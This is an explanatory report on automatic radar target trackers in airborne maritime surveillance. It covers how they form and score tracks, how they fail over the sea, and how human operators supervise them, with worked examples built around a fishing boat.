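# How human operators supervise automatic target trackers in airborne maritime surveillance, and how aids can help them

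## What does an automatic tracker do on a maritime surveillance aircraft?

A maritime surveillance aircraft patrols an area of sea to find out which vessels are there, where they are heading, and whether a navy, a coastguard or a rescue service needs to respond to any of them. Its main sensor is a radar, which may detect hundreds of objects on each sweep of its antenna over a busy sea. An automatic target tracker, or simply a tracker, is software that works out which of these detections belong to the same object and keeps a running estimate of each object's position and movement. This lets the crew see a map of moving vessels rather than unconnected detections.

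Trackers make mistakes, so a person has to supervise them, usually a radar or sensor operator who also has other duties. The operator starts, checks, corrects and deletes tracks. Human-factors researchers call this supervisory control, in which a person instructs, monitors and corrects automation that does the task. An aid is a function that helps the operator supervise the tracker, such as an alert, a display or a suggested correction.

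### A surveillance flight

A flight consists of searching, detecting, tracking, identifying and reporting, and on a busy day the crew does all of these at once for different vessels. *Application of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve Autonomy* (Brown, 2023) describes the usual sequence on a crewed aircraft. The pilots fly through a defined search area while the radar scans 360 degrees, registers detections and forms tracks from them. The operator reviews the tracks and chooses which to investigate based on position, speed and anything abnormal. If still unsure about a vessel, the operator asks the pilots to fly towards it, because the radar picture is sharper at shorter range. The pilots continue the approach until the operator is confident about what the vessel is and what to do about it.

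This is an engineer's outline of current practice. Brown had two supervisors from the radar manufacturer Leonardo, which helped to fund the work. Brown also planned to study the company's radar operators, but the coronavirus pandemic prevented it.

Radar is the main search sensor because it works at long range and in poor visibility, but an echo alone reveals little about the type of vessel. Cameras give a direct image that makes a vessel easier to identify (Kemkemian, 2024, *Ships detection by maritime radars*), though their range can be limited. The radar can also produce images. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from successive points along the aircraft's path into a detailed picture, and inverse synthetic aperture radar uses the vessel's own rolling and pitching to build up its outline. The aircraft also carries a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which vessels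 use to broadcast their identity, position and course over VHF radio. However, many small boats do not carry AIS, and a crew with something to hide can switch it off.

The operator works at a console that combines these sources. The mission system on the US Coast Guard's HC-130J, a four-engined patrol aircraft, has two such consoles, which according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Minotaur Mission System* combine video, flight data and other sensor information. For an uncrewed aircraft, the console is in a ground station, which is sometimes across an ocean from the aircraft.

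### One fishing boat, from first echo to report

A plot is one radar detection, with a position and a time, and it may come from a vessel or from noise. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, course and speed, built from successive plots. On Saab's airborne early-warning aircraft, which watch the air as well as the sea, operators see a plot as a small dot and a track as an icon with a speed, a trail of earlier positions and a line that projects the object's motion forward (Bung Tidblom and Jansson, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*).

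Suppose a twelve-metre fishing boat without AIS is working near the edge of an area closed to fishing. The radar receives an echo from the boat that is slightly stronger than the echoes from the surrounding waves, and its processor registers a plot. At this stage, the plot could just as well be a breaking wave. If the antenna comes round again ten seconds later, a boat making eight knots has moved about forty metres, and a second plot appears close to the first. After a few more plots that fit the motion of a slow vessel, the tracker opens a track. On each further sweep, it predicts the boat's position, looks for a plot nearby and updates the estimate. Other software compares the track with AIS reports from the area, finds no match and leaves the track unnamed.

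So far, the process has needed no input from the operator, whose first task is to notice that this track, among all the others on the screen, deserves attention. In Brown's simulated missions, the cues for choosing a track were its position relative to designated zones, the absence of AIS, and an unusual speed or size. The fishing boat shows the first two. The operator can now confine the radar's scan to the sector that contains the boat, so that the beam returns to it more often, or try to contact the boat by radio. If neither is enough to identify it, the operator asks the pilots to turn towards it. A radar image gives a rough length and shape, and at closer range the camera shows nets in the water. The operator labels the track as a fishing vessel and sends its position, course and activity to the fisheries authority.

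Throughout, the tracker has kept updating the boat's position, and every later step has depended on those updates. If the track slips onto a second boat a few hundred metres away while the operator is busy on the radio, the label moves with it, and a patrol vessel may set off after the wrong boat. In a rescue, the same error can delay help to a casualty. The U.S. Coast Guard's *First Coast Guard Minotaur Aircraft Conducts Search And Rescue* (2017) describes an HC-130J crew giving a sailboat's location to a helicopter crew, who then took a man to hospital.

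### How tracking passed from people to computers

The best-documented account of the change comes from warships, which tracked aircraft and missiles. According to Bath's *Terrier/Tartar*, most US Navy ships in 1981 still tracked targets much as they had in the 1940s. An operator watched a round display with the ship at its centre, picked out an aircraft's echo, marked it, and looked for it again near the same place each time the radar beam came round. Consoles made marking quick, and a computer calculated the target's speed from successive marks, but the operator still had to judge which echo belonged to which aircraft.

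Emch and Kirkland, in *Search Radar Automation*, report tests from the 1960s in which one operator working by hand could accurately track at most six aircraft, with a radar that swept every eight to ten seconds and no interference on the screen. Clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from waves, land or weather, cut that number drastically. Navies had coped by adding people. A senior operator searched for new targets and handed each one to an assistant, who followed it until it disappeared. This became harder once budgets required smaller crews and the likely attack involved many aircraft at once.

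The first attempts to automate tracking worked badly in clutter. After the Second World War, Bell Telephone Laboratories built analogue tracking equipment for several cruisers, but in clutter it lost real tracks and produced false ones. A later digital system aboard the carrier USS Oriskany used one fixed threshold for how strong an echo had to be to count as a detection, and clutter swamped the computer with false targets. One useful part of the Bell equipment moved a cursor to where an aircraft was expected to appear next, once an operator had marked it a few times. This helped the operator to track, whereas present aids help the operator to supervise an automatic tracker.

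Emch and Kirkland recall that most officers in the ships' combat information centres believed their operators were already following every target of interest. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which wanted to build an automatic system, tested this belief. Its engineers went aboard the USS Mahan in the Gulf of Tonkin and recorded the raw radar signal together with the tracks that the ship's operators entered. Ashore, they replayed a month of recordings one sweep at a time and reconstructed the aircraft tracks by hand. The reconstructed tracks agreed extremely poorly with those the operators had entered. Operators had become confused when tracks crossed or echoes faded, and had missed many aircraft near clutter. An experimental automatic tracker found and held the great majority of the tracks in the same recordings.

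The next system, SYS-1, combined special electronics with a computer program. The electronics set the detection threshold from the background around each echo, so that rough sea or rain did not flood the computer with false detections. The program then built tracks from the echoes that passed the threshold. Bath describes the aim as doing what the operator did, but everywhere within radar coverage at once. On the destroyer USS Somers in 1973, a plot covering 27 minutes held 143 tracks. The time to point the ship's fire-control radars at a target fell from minutes to seconds.

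A second destroyer, USS Towers, tested the full version of SYS-1 in 1978. Early in the trials it produced too many false tracks, and the engineers had to change the program. The Navy's operational test force then ran 26 days of trials at sea with more than 300 aircraft sorties, using the ship's own crew and barring the developers from any contact. In these trials, two operators tracked aircraft by hand while SYS-1 tracked them automatically. Frekko's *Terrier/Tartar* describes how the comparison worked but gives no scores. The test force concluded that SYS-1 was a significant improvement on manual systems. Everything cited here about SYS-1 comes from the journal of the laboratory that invented it, so the independent trial deserves more weight than the laboratory's own praise.

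SYS-1 still had an operator, who, according to Frekko, "continually monitors the tracking output" and can make manual entries as judgement requires. An operator also helped to tell the program how severe the clutter was, which changed how readily it accepted new detections. On the Towers, one of the two consoles was called the detector/tracker monitor. Instead of spending each watch marking echoes, the operator now looked at tracks the computer had made and decided whether to believe them.

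The limit of six aircraft does not transfer directly to boats. A jet covers a couple of kilometres between sweeps, and the operator has to find it again after each one. A fishing boat hardly moves in that time, so an operator could leave it for several minutes and still find it. But a busy strait may hold hundreds of vessels, some so close together that an operator could confuse them after a few minutes.

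### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The P-8A Poseidon, a military version of the Boeing 737, is the main crewed example. Army Recognition lists a crew of two pilots, three naval flight officers and four enlisted operators. A mission commander quoted in the RAF's *The Watchful Eye* describes the job as placing the aircraft so that its sensors work as well as they can. The crew also hunts submarines with sonobuoys dropped into the water, so monitoring surface vessels is one of several tasks. The US Navy is still buying the aircraft's APY-10 radar. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks RTX for airborne radar to handle anti-submarine warfare* (2026) reports a contract worth $85.8 million and lists "additional target track capabilities" among the radar's advantages over its predecessor.

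The MQ-4C Triton is an uncrewed aircraft that flies above 50,000 feet for more than 24 hours, according to *MQ-4C Triton*, a page from the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). Each ground station has a crew of five: an air vehicle operator, a tactical coordinator, two mission payload operators and a signals intelligence coordinator. Seapower reported that during Triton's first deployment, to the western Pacific, most of the squadron's crew worked in Jacksonville, Florida. Australia has also begun to use Triton, with three aircraft delivered and an in-service date of 19 June 2025 (Australian National Audit Office, 2025). The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, presents Triton as a partner for crewed aircraft and says in ASDNews' *Unmatched Maritime Surveillance* (2026) that its long watch over wide areas frees those aircraft for other missions.

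Manufacturers describe the tracking itself in generous terms:

- Northrop Grumman's *MQ-4C Triton* says that the aircraft's radar can detect and track every surface vessel out to the horizon.
- General Atomics' *Japan Maritime Defense Force Selects SeaGuardians From GA-ASI* says that its uncrewed SeaGuardian tracks vessels automatically and matches AIS transmissions to radar tracks.
- Leonardo says that its Seaspray radar, one of those offered for SeaGuardian, can track and classify hundreds of vessels.
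- Microwaves & RF's *Maritime Radar Capable of Tracking Thousands of Targets Simultaneously* (2013) reports a figure of thousands for Raytheon's SeaVue XMC.

These figures give the number of tracks a system can hold, whether or not each one follows a real vessel. Claims about the operator call for similar care. In 2015 the U.S. Coast Guard said that its Minotaur software reduces operator workload, two years before the first of its aircraft with that software flew an operational rescue.

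On both kinds of aircraft, software maintains the tracks and people interpret them. The main differences are in the operator's working conditions. An operator in a ground station depends on a data link, and Brown cites trials of remotely operated aircraft in which dropouts and delays kept information from reaching operators in time. A flight of 24 hours or more also outlasts any one person's shift, so the incoming operator takes over a picture built up over many sweeps and has to learn which tracks the previous operator doubted.

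An operator cannot closely supervise every track because there are too many. From 50,000 feet the radar horizon is roughly 275 nautical miles away, which encloses more than 800,000 square kilometres of sea. Military Embedded Systems notes that near coasts anything afloat, including debris and rubbish, can appear as a target, and that the count runs into thousands. An operator who spent five seconds on each of a thousand tracks would need 83 minutes to check them all once, and in that time a vessel making ten knots would travel almost 14 nautical miles. So at any moment, no one has recently checked most of the tracks. The engineers who exposed the operators' errors in the Gulf of Tonkin could replay a recording as slowly as they liked, but an operator in flight has to notice the tracker's errors as they happen, among far more tracks than one person could follow by hand.

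## How does a tracker turn radar detections into tracks?

A tracker repeats the same short calculation each time the radar beam returns to a stretch of sea. Hendeby and Karlsson (2019), in *Target Tracking Le 3*, a set of lecture notes from Linköping University in Sweden, describe the standard steps:

1. Predict where each tracked vessel should be by now.
2. Draw a gate around each predicted position and ignore the plots outside it.
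3. Associate plots inside the gate with the track.
4. Update the track's position, course and speed from those plots.
5. Start provisional tracks from plots that fit no existing track.
6. Coast the tracks that received no plot, and delete those that have gone without one for too long.

Trackers for air traffic control, warships and patrol aircraft all follow the same steps. The inputs differ on a maritime aircraft, where the targets are slow vessels, the radar itself is moving, and the background is sea clutter.

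### From echo to plot

The radar divides the sea into cells by range and bearing and measures the strength of the echo from each one. Constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, a common way to pick out vessels, sets each cell's threshold from the surrounding echoes, as SYS-1 does. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (Sweeney, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that CFAR works best when the clutter is even. It can produce many false detections when the clutter fluctuates, as it does over waves.

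Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false detections, because a radar image has so many cells. The shore radar near Trondheim, Norway, used in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) produces images of up to 2,048 by 720 cells, or about 1.5 million. If one cell in a thousand gave a false detection, an image of that size would contain almost 1,500 of them.

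A vessel usually fills several neighbouring cells, so the software groups adjacent detections and records the centre of each group as one plot. It must also use the aircraft's position and heading to convert each plot's range and bearing into a map position. A bearing error of a tenth of a degree displaces a plot by 100 metres at a range of 57 kilometres, and by 200 metres at twice that range.

Any threshold discards some weak echoes from small boats. Track-before-detect methods avoid this by searching the raw radar images for faint echoes that move consistently from scan to scan. Herrmann and colleagues note that real systems rarely use these methods because they need so much computation. Their system reduces the computation by sending strong echoes, such as those from ferries and cargo ships, to a conventional tracker and using track-before-detect only for weak ones. They ran it on real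 data from the Trondheim radar and checked the tracks against satellite positioning and AIS. The result does not apply directly to aircraft, because the system removes land echoes using a map built from many earlier images taken from the same spot.

### Predicting and updating a track

The usual tool for following a vessel is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a new measurement according to how uncertain each one is. For every track, the filter stores a state x, which lists the vessel's position and speed along two axes, and a covariance P, a table of how uncertain those values are and how their errors are related. On each scan it first predicts:

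- x⁻ = F x
- P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

Multiplying by F moves the vessel's estimated position forward at constant velocity, so the predicted position is the old position plus the velocity times T, the time between scans. Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns exchanged. Q adds uncertainty for anything the vessel might do between scans, such as turning.

When a plot z arrives, the filter calculates the difference v between the plot and the predicted position, and the covariance S of that difference:

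- v = z − H x⁻
- S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

H picks the position out of the state, and R describes the radar's measurement error. The update is then:

- K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹
- x = x⁻ + K v
- P = P⁻ − K S Kᵀ

K, the gain, sets how much of the difference the filter accepts.

In the fishing boat example, the radar returns to the boat every ten seconds. Suppose that, along one axis, the predicted position has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 60 metres and the radar has one of 80 metres. The squares of these errors add up to 3,600 + 6,400 = 10,000, so the plot typically falls √10,000 = 100 metres from the prediction. The gain is 3,600 / 10,000 = 0.36. A plot 100 metres ahead of the prediction therefore moves the position estimate forward by 36 metres, and the estimate's typical error falls from 60 metres to 48. The filter also raises its estimate of the boat's speed, because a boat ahead of its predicted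 position has probably been moving faster than estimated.

A constant-velocity model suits a cargo ship on passage better than a boat that keeps turning. For vessels that manoeuvre, trackers commonly run several filters side by side, for example one for constant velocity, one for acceleration and one for a steady turn. They weight each filter by how well it has predicted recent plots. Engineers call this an interacting multiple model (IMM) filter.

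### How large is the gate?

The tracker tests whether a plot could belong to a track by calculating its squared normalised distance from the prediction:

- d² = vᵀ S⁻¹ v

The tracker accepts the plot if d² is no more than a threshold. When the typical error is the same along both axes and the two errors are unrelated, d² is the squared distance in metres divided by the squared typical error. If the filter's assumptions hold and the radar has detected the vessel, a tracker with a threshold of 9.21 accepts the vessel's own plot 99% of the time.

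With a typical error of 100 metres per axis, this gate is a circle with a radius of 303 metres and an area of π × 9.21 × 100 × 100 square metres, or 0.29 square kilometres. If sea clutter produces 0.5 false plots per square kilometre on each scan, the gate contains 0.145 false plots on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13%. If the typical error doubles to 200 metres, the area quadruples to 1.16 square kilometres and the chance rises to 44%.

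These figures assume that false plots fall evenly over the sea. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, doubted that a Poisson model with a fixed density suits clutter, which can concentrate in some areas. A gate over a patch of breaking waves would then hold more false plots than average.

If the boat's speed is uncertain by 3.5 metres per second on each axis and the radar misses the boat four times in a row, the typical error grows from 100 metres to about 200 by the fifth scan, 50 seconds after the last plot. The gate has to grow too, because the boat may have turned. A speedboat that made a right-angle turn at 30 knots just after its last plot would be 218 metres from its predicted position after one scan, well inside the original gate. After five scans it would be almost 1,100 metres away, outside even the enlarged gate,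 which has a radius of 607 metres. A designer who widens the gate to catch such boats lets in more clutter everywhere else. The size of the gate also affects how people use the tracker.

### What happens when two plots fall in one gate

Suppose one plot lies 100 metres ahead of the fishing boat's predicted position and another lies 200 metres behind it. Both are inside the 303-metre gate, but at most one comes from the boat.

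Nearest-neighbour association updates the track with the closer plot as if that plot certainly came from the boat. The estimate moves forward 36 metres and its stated error falls to 48 metres, even if the plot came from a wave. Bar-Shalom and Tse identified this false confidence as a cause of lost tracks. After a wrong choice, the next gate is in the wrong place and too small for the true error, so the boat's next plot may fall outside it.

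The two researchers proposed probabilistic data association (PDA), which uses every plot in the gate and weights each by the probability that it came from the vessel. If the tracker knows the density of false plots, β, the calculation for each plot is:

- a = P_D × p(z) / β

P_D is the probability that the radar detects the vessel on one scan, and p(z) is the probability density of the vessel's plot at that spot, which is highest at the predicted position. The possibility that neither plot came from the vessel gets the value 1 − P_D P_G, where P_G is the probability that the vessel's plot falls inside the gate. The tracker divides each value by the total to get the weights.

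With a detection probability of 0.7 and the same clutter as before, the nearer plot gets a weight of 80%, the farther one 18%, and the possibility that neither came from the target 2%. The weighted difference is 44 metres ahead of the prediction, so the estimate moves forward only 16 metres. The two plots would move the estimate in opposite directions, so its typical error rises from 60 metres before the scan to 64 metres, and the next gate is larger as a result.

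Bar-Shalom and Tse tested PDA on a simulated target under thrust, drag and gravity, followed by two sensors that measured only angles. In 50 runs, PDA lost fewer tracks than nearest-neighbour association as clutter increased. It needed 1.4 times as much computation with two plots in the gate and 1.8 times with four. The target moved more like a missile than a boat, and PDA assumed that it would not manoeuvre, so the test is better evidence for the principle than for performance at sea.

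Multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones the choice. *An algorithm for tracking multiple targets* (Reid, 1979) describes a method that calculates the probability that each plot came from a known target, a new target or no target at all, and keeps the competing hypotheses as new scans arrive. For the fishing boat, one hypothesis continues the track from the plot ahead, another continues it from the plot behind, and a third assumes that the radar missed the boat. If the plot ahead was a wave, the next scan will probably show nothing where the first hypothesis predicts the boat, and that hypothesis will become less probable.

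The number of versions grows quickly. In *Target Tracking Le 5*, Hendeby and Karlsson (2019) give an example in which a scan with two tracks and three plots has 30 possible explanations. If every later scan multiplied the number by 30, there would be 27,000 after the third. Trackers therefore delete versions whose probability falls below a limit such as 0.1%, merge versions that are nearly the same, and make each choice final after a few scans. They usually display only the most probable version, so a track on the operator's screen can jump when another version becomes the most probable.

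*Multiple hypothesis tracking for multiple target tracking* (Blackman, 2004) calls this approach the generally preferred one for modern systems. Blackman worked for Raytheon, a radar manufacturer, and was writing about tracking in general, so the paper does not show which method any particular patrol aircraft uses.

### Vessels close together

When the gates of two boats overlap, a tracker that handles each track separately can give the same plot to both. Global nearest-neighbour association prevents this by choosing the best combination for all the tracks at once and using each plot only once. Joint probabilistic data association extends the weighting method to consider all the tracks together. *The probabilistic data association filter* (Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang, 2009) calls choosing one plot a hard decision and weighting several a soft one.

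Both soft and hard decisions distort the tracks of vessels that are close together. Coraluppi, in *Fundamentals and Advances in Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking*, explains that soft decisions tend to pull two close tracks together, because each track takes in some of its neighbour's plots. Hard decisions tend to push them apart. When two boats are side by side, the tracker keeps assigning the left-hand plot to the left-hand track, even on scans when measurement errors have reversed the plots. The left-hand track therefore settles too far left and the right-hand one too far right, and more scans do not average this error out.

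Hendeby and Karlsson (2019), in *Target Tracking Le 4*, recommend global nearest-neighbour association for well-separated targets and advise against it for close ones. In their demonstration, it exchanged the labels of two tracks, and it lost a track halfway through and restarted it as a new one. Joint probabilistic data association lost no tracks on the same problem, but it too exchanged labels. For an operator who has already identified one of the targets, exchanged labels may be a more serious error than a lost track, because both tracks still look normal.

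### Starting and deleting tracks

On each scan, the tracker matches plots to established tracks first, then to provisional ones. Any leftover plots start new provisional tracks, which trackers typically keep off the operator's screen until later plots confirm them.

A single plot gives no course or speed. Some trackers start with a speed of zero and a large uncertainty, and others wait for a second plot and calculate the speed from the two positions. If each position has an error of 80 metres and the plots are ten seconds apart, the calculated speed is uncertain by about 11 metres per second, or 22 knots. That is nearly three times the speed of a boat making eight knots, so the first course and speed calculated for such a boat are very unreliable.

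The simplest rule for confirming a track counts plots. Under a "3 plots in 4 scans" rule, a boat that the radar detects with probability 0.7 on each scan qualifies if it produces exactly three plots or all four:

- 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.65

In any four scans, the tracker has about a two-in-three chance of starting a track on the boat. If the detection probability is 0.4, as it might be for a smaller boat or in a rougher sea, the chance drops to 18%. The tracker can still start a track on later scans, but the track is likely to appear late.

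Clutter can satisfy the same rule. Once a false plot has started a provisional track, two more false plots in the next three scans will confirm it. This happens 5% of the time when the chance of a false plot in the gate is 13% per scan, and 41% of the time in the larger gate, where the chance is 44%.

Suppose the tracker deletes a track after five straight misses. At a detection probability of 0.7, the chance of missing the boat on five given scans is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. At 0.4, it is 0.6⁵, or 8%. The longer the boat is tracked, the more likely it is that a run of five misses will occur. If q is the probability of a miss, the average wait for such a run is (1 − q⁵) / ((1 − q) q⁵) scans. At a detection probability of 0.7, this is 587 scans, or 98 minutes at ten seconds each. At 0.4, it is 30 scans, or about five minutes. Coraluppi derives averages of this kind so that designers can predict how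 often a target's track will break into fragments. On these figures, a small boat with a detection probability of 0.4 that stays in view for an hour could appear as a string of short tracks.

These calculations leave out false plots that fall in the gate, which a counting rule treats as hits. When a vessel has gone into harbour and only clutter remains, its track lasts 8 scans on average if the chance of a false plot on each scan is 13%. If the chance is 44%, the track lasts 39 scans, or more than six minutes.

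### How the tracker scores a track

Instead of only counting plots, a tracker can score how well they fit. Bar-Shalom, Blackman and Fitzgerald (2007), in *Dimensionless score function for multiple hypothesis tracking*, base the score on a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a plot would be if it came from the tracked object with how probable it would be if it had some other origin. Trackers add up the logarithms of these ratios. In the version that Hendeby and Karlsson teach, a track often starts with a score L of 0, and each scan changes it in one of two ways:

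- with a plot: L = old L + ln(P_D P_G p(z) / β)
- without a plot: L = old L + ln(1 − P_D P_G)

The probability that the track follows a real object is then e^L / (1 + e^L).

For the fishing boat, with the same detection probability and clutter as before, a plot at the predicted position adds 3.1 to the score, and one 100 metres off adds 2.6. A miss subtracts 1.2, and a plot at the edge of the gate subtracts 1.5. A plot at the edge is therefore worse evidence than no plot, although a counting rule would treat it as a success.

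The tracker confirms a provisional track when its score rises to one threshold and deletes it when the score falls to another. The designer sets both thresholds from the acceptable chances of confirming a false track and of rejecting a real one. If these chances are 0.1% and 5%, the thresholds are 6.9 and −3.0. Three plots, each 100 metres off, raise the boat's score to 7.8, so the tracker confirms its track. Three misses lower a new track's score to −3.5, so the tracker deletes it. If clutter were ten times as dense, a plot 100 metres off would add only 0.3, and the tracker would need 24 such plots in a row to confirm the boat's track.

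A score that keeps accumulating makes old tracks hard to remove. After 100 plots that each add 2.6, a track's score is about 260, and it would take about 220 misses, or 37 minutes, to bring it back to zero. The displayed quality would then reflect the track's history more than its present condition. Designers can prevent this by capping the score, counting only recent scans, or giving older scans less weight.

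SYS-1, the US Navy system described earlier, calculated a quality value for each of the ship's three radars, combined them into one number and sorted tracks into quality levels. According to Frekko, these levels were based on the probability that a track was valid. In all these schemes, quality measures how well the plots support the track, not whether the label is still right. If the fishing boat's track switches to a second boat that the radar detects well, the track's quality may improve.

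### What an operator can adjust

SYS-1's criteria for accepting a detection depended on the operator's input on clutter and on how busy the computers were, so a heavy load could change the system's sensitivity without any action by the operator. SYS-1 was a warship system, and the controls on a maritime aircraft may differ. But a tracker of the kind described here has the following settings, whose values either the operator or an engineer has to choose.

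| Setting | Benefit of raising it | Cost of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | Fewer false plots | The radar misses more small boats |
| Gate threshold | The tracker keeps more vessels that turn | More false plots enter the gate |
| Allowance for manoeuvres (Q) | Tracks follow turns sooner | Wider gates, and less steady course and speed |
| Plots needed to start a track | Fewer false tracks | Real tracks start later |
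| Misses allowed before deletion | Tracks on weak targets last longer | False and outdated tracks last longer |
| Assumed density of false plots (β) | Fewer false tracks in rough water | Real tracks take longer to confirm |

No single setting suits the whole radar picture. One scan may cover both a sheltered bay and a stretch of breaking waves, and a setting that suits the waves will delay tracks in the bay. The operator can partly compensate by hand, for example by starting a track on a boat that the tracker has not yet confirmed.

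### Learned trackers in 2025 and 2026

Recent research keeps the cycle but replaces single steps with neural networks, which learn from examples. Several of these projects use a transformer, a neural network that learns how relevant each part of its input is to every other part.

Sweeney and colleagues replaced the detector with a transformer that takes a radar image and marks where vessels are likely to be. A conventional tracker then handles prediction, association and updating. The transformer's confidence in a detection also affects how readily the tracker starts a new track from it. They trained the transformer on 12,000 simulated images from an airborne scanning radar and used another 3,000 to check the training. They compared it with CFAR detection on simulated sequences of 50 images containing three moving targets.

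The transformer gave lower tracking errors at all three target strengths. The difference was clearest for the weakest targets, whose echoes were on average about twice as strong as the clutter. In a sample run, the transformer version tracked all three of these targets, while the CFAR version struggled to establish tracks. With no targets present, the two produced false tracks at similar rates, though CFAR did better in one of the two set-ups. The transformer version took 82 seconds to process a sequence, and the CFAR version took 63. The researchers kept the targets well apart, so the experiment did not test association where it is hardest, between targets that are close together. They also used simulated clutter for both training and testing, so performance on a real sea could be worse.

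Other projects change how the tracker predicts a target's movement or associates detections with tracks. *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) adds a transformer to an IMM filter that also uses the usual models for constant velocity, acceleration and turning. The transformer predicts a target's next state from its past radar measurements, including Doppler, which shows how fast the target is approaching or receding. The filter weights this prediction against the others, so it can fall back on the physical models when the transformer predicts badly. *Radar Tracker* (2025), which is not a maritime project, uses a transformer to extract features from each object's radar detections, so the tracker can use more than position to associate detections when objects are close together.

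New designs still use conventional association. *NavEYE* (2026), a system for uncrewed or highly automated surface craft, matches radar tracks to AIS reports by position, speed and course. It applies a distance gate, then finds the best one-to-one assignment, much as global nearest-neighbour association does with plots and tracks.

None of these projects reports a learned tracker in use on a maritime aircraft, though a manufacturer could have fielded one without publishing the details. The simulation by Sweeney and colleagues is closest to the operator's situation, but its network only supplies the plots. Gates, association and rules for starting tracks still turn those plots into tracks, so an operator would have to supervise the same kinds of decisions as before.

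## How do trackers fail over the sea?

A tracker makes errors when the radar supplies no plot from a vessel or supplies one from something else, or when the tracker assigns a real plot to the wrong track. Some of these errors are easy to see, such as a track that jumps or disappears, but others look exactly like normal tracking.

Published measurements of these failures on patrol aircraft are scarce, so most of the figures below are calculated with the ten-second scan and the radar errors from the fishing boat example. The measured results come from a laboratory and a warship.

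### Missing and late tracks

A tracker forms no track for a vessel whose echo rarely passes the detection threshold. The echo has to stand out from sea clutter, which grows stronger with the wind and as the radar beam points down more steeply. A high aircraft therefore receives more clutter from a given patch of water than a ship does. Flying lower reduces the clutter, but swell can then hide a small boat at times.

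Radars that watch for aircraft use Doppler shift to remove much of their clutter, because a jet moves far faster than waves do. This works less well for small boats, which may not move much faster than the waves. The patrol aircraft's own motion adds to the problem. The two edges of the radar beam point at slightly different angles to the aircraft's course, so still water at one edge seems to approach or recede at a different speed from still water at the other. For an aircraft flying at 200 knots and looking sideways with a beam two degrees (0.035 radians) wide, the difference is 200 × 0.035 = 7 knots. A boat that approaches or recedes at less than about 3.5 knots therefore has the same Doppler shift as some of the water around it.

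Trackers also lose tracks in dense traffic and near coastlines. At 50 kilometres, a two-degree beam is about 1.7 kilometres wide, and two boats inside it at the same range produce a single plot. Near land, the software commonly uses a stored map to blank out echoes from the shore, and a boat inside the blanked strip produces no plots.

A boat with a weak echo may still get a track eventually. Under the rule of three plots in four scans, the average wait is 48 seconds at a detection probability of 0.7, a little over two minutes at 0.4, and 11 minutes at 0.2. In 11 minutes an aircraft at 200 knots covers almost 37 nautical miles, so it may have left the boat well behind before the track appears.

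Until then the operator sees empty water or, if the display shows plots, a few dots that come and go. When the display is empty, the operator cannot tell whether nothing is there or the radar cannot detect it. In a rescue, the crew may record the area as searched and move on.

### False tracks

Breaking waves give short, strong echoes. The waves tend to cluster where wind, current or shallow water steepens the sea, so false plots cluster too. At the clutter density used earlier, 0.5 false plots per square kilometre, a rough patch ten kilometres square produces 50 false plots per scan. If 5% of them become confirmed tracks, and each track lasts eight scans, the patch contains about 20 false tracks at any moment.

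The operator can often recognise false tracks caused by waves. They are short-lived, they change course and speed abruptly, several appear in the same area, and none has a matching AIS report. But a small wooden boat at the limit of detection can show all of these signs, so an operator who deletes a patch of 20 such tracks may delete the boat as well. Investigating each track instead means sending the aircraft to look at waves, and at 200 knots a track 30 nautical miles away is nine minutes' flight each way.

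Coastlines produce false tracks of a different kind. An error of half a degree in the aircraft's heading shifts the radar picture sideways by about 440 metres at a range of 50 kilometres. The stored map then no longer covers the land exactly, so a strip of shore appears as a row of plots. The resulting tracks lie along the coast, which helps the operator recognise them, though small boats also work close inshore.

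### Lost and broken tracks

A tracker loses a vessel that turns sharply out of its gate or whose echo fades for too long. It can also lose a vessel because the radar has stopped scanning it, often as a result of the crew's own decisions. When the operator narrows the scan to the sector around the fishing boat, every track outside that sector coasts. Tracks also coast when the radar stops scanning to image one vessel, or when the aircraft turns and its structure blocks the antenna's view.

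If the radar spends two minutes on another task, the gate of a coasting track grows to a radius of about 1.3 kilometres, assuming the speed uncertainty used earlier. In rough water, the gate then contains two or three false plots when the radar returns. The tracker may attach the track to one of them and follow clutter instead of the boat.

A coasting track moves in a straight line at constant speed because no new plots update it. Unless the display marks it as coasting, it looks steadier than a track that is still being updated. If the boat turns, the operator cannot see the turn, and anyone who flies to the displayed position may find nothing there.

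If the tracker deletes the track and later detects the boat again, it starts a new track with a new number and no label. The operator sees one vessel disappear and another appear. Nothing on the screen links the two tracks, so the work of identifying the boat is lost, and the crew may count the boat twice in its report.

People can miss a track's disappearance even when they are watching for it. Fox, Stephenson and colleagues, in *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks* (2023), asked 29 people to watch two, four or six red circles on a simulated radar display. About every 30 seconds, one circle vanished for one to four seconds, and participants pressed a pedal when they noticed. Accuracy was 96.5% with two circles, 89.5% with four and 78.3% with six. Adding several hundred other tracks to the display reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 79.7%.

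The researchers meant the disappearances to imitate jamming. The participants came from a university and a volunteer panel at an air force base, so a trained operator might do better at the same task. But the participants knew which few objects mattered and that one would soon vanish, whereas an operator on patrol has many more tracks to watch and no such warning.

### Duplicate tracks

A long ship can produce two plots. A 300-metre tanker covers 20 radar cells if each cell is 15 metres deep, and when its middle reflects weakly, the software may record the bow and the superstructure as separate objects. A tracker that uses only one plot per track then starts a second track from the leftover plot.

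Duplicates also arise when an aircraft combines its own tracks with those of a ship or another aircraft. If the aircraft's measured heading is off by half a degree, a vessel 100 kilometres away appears about 870 metres from its true position. The other unit reports the vessel in the right place, so the software may treat the two reports as separate vessels.

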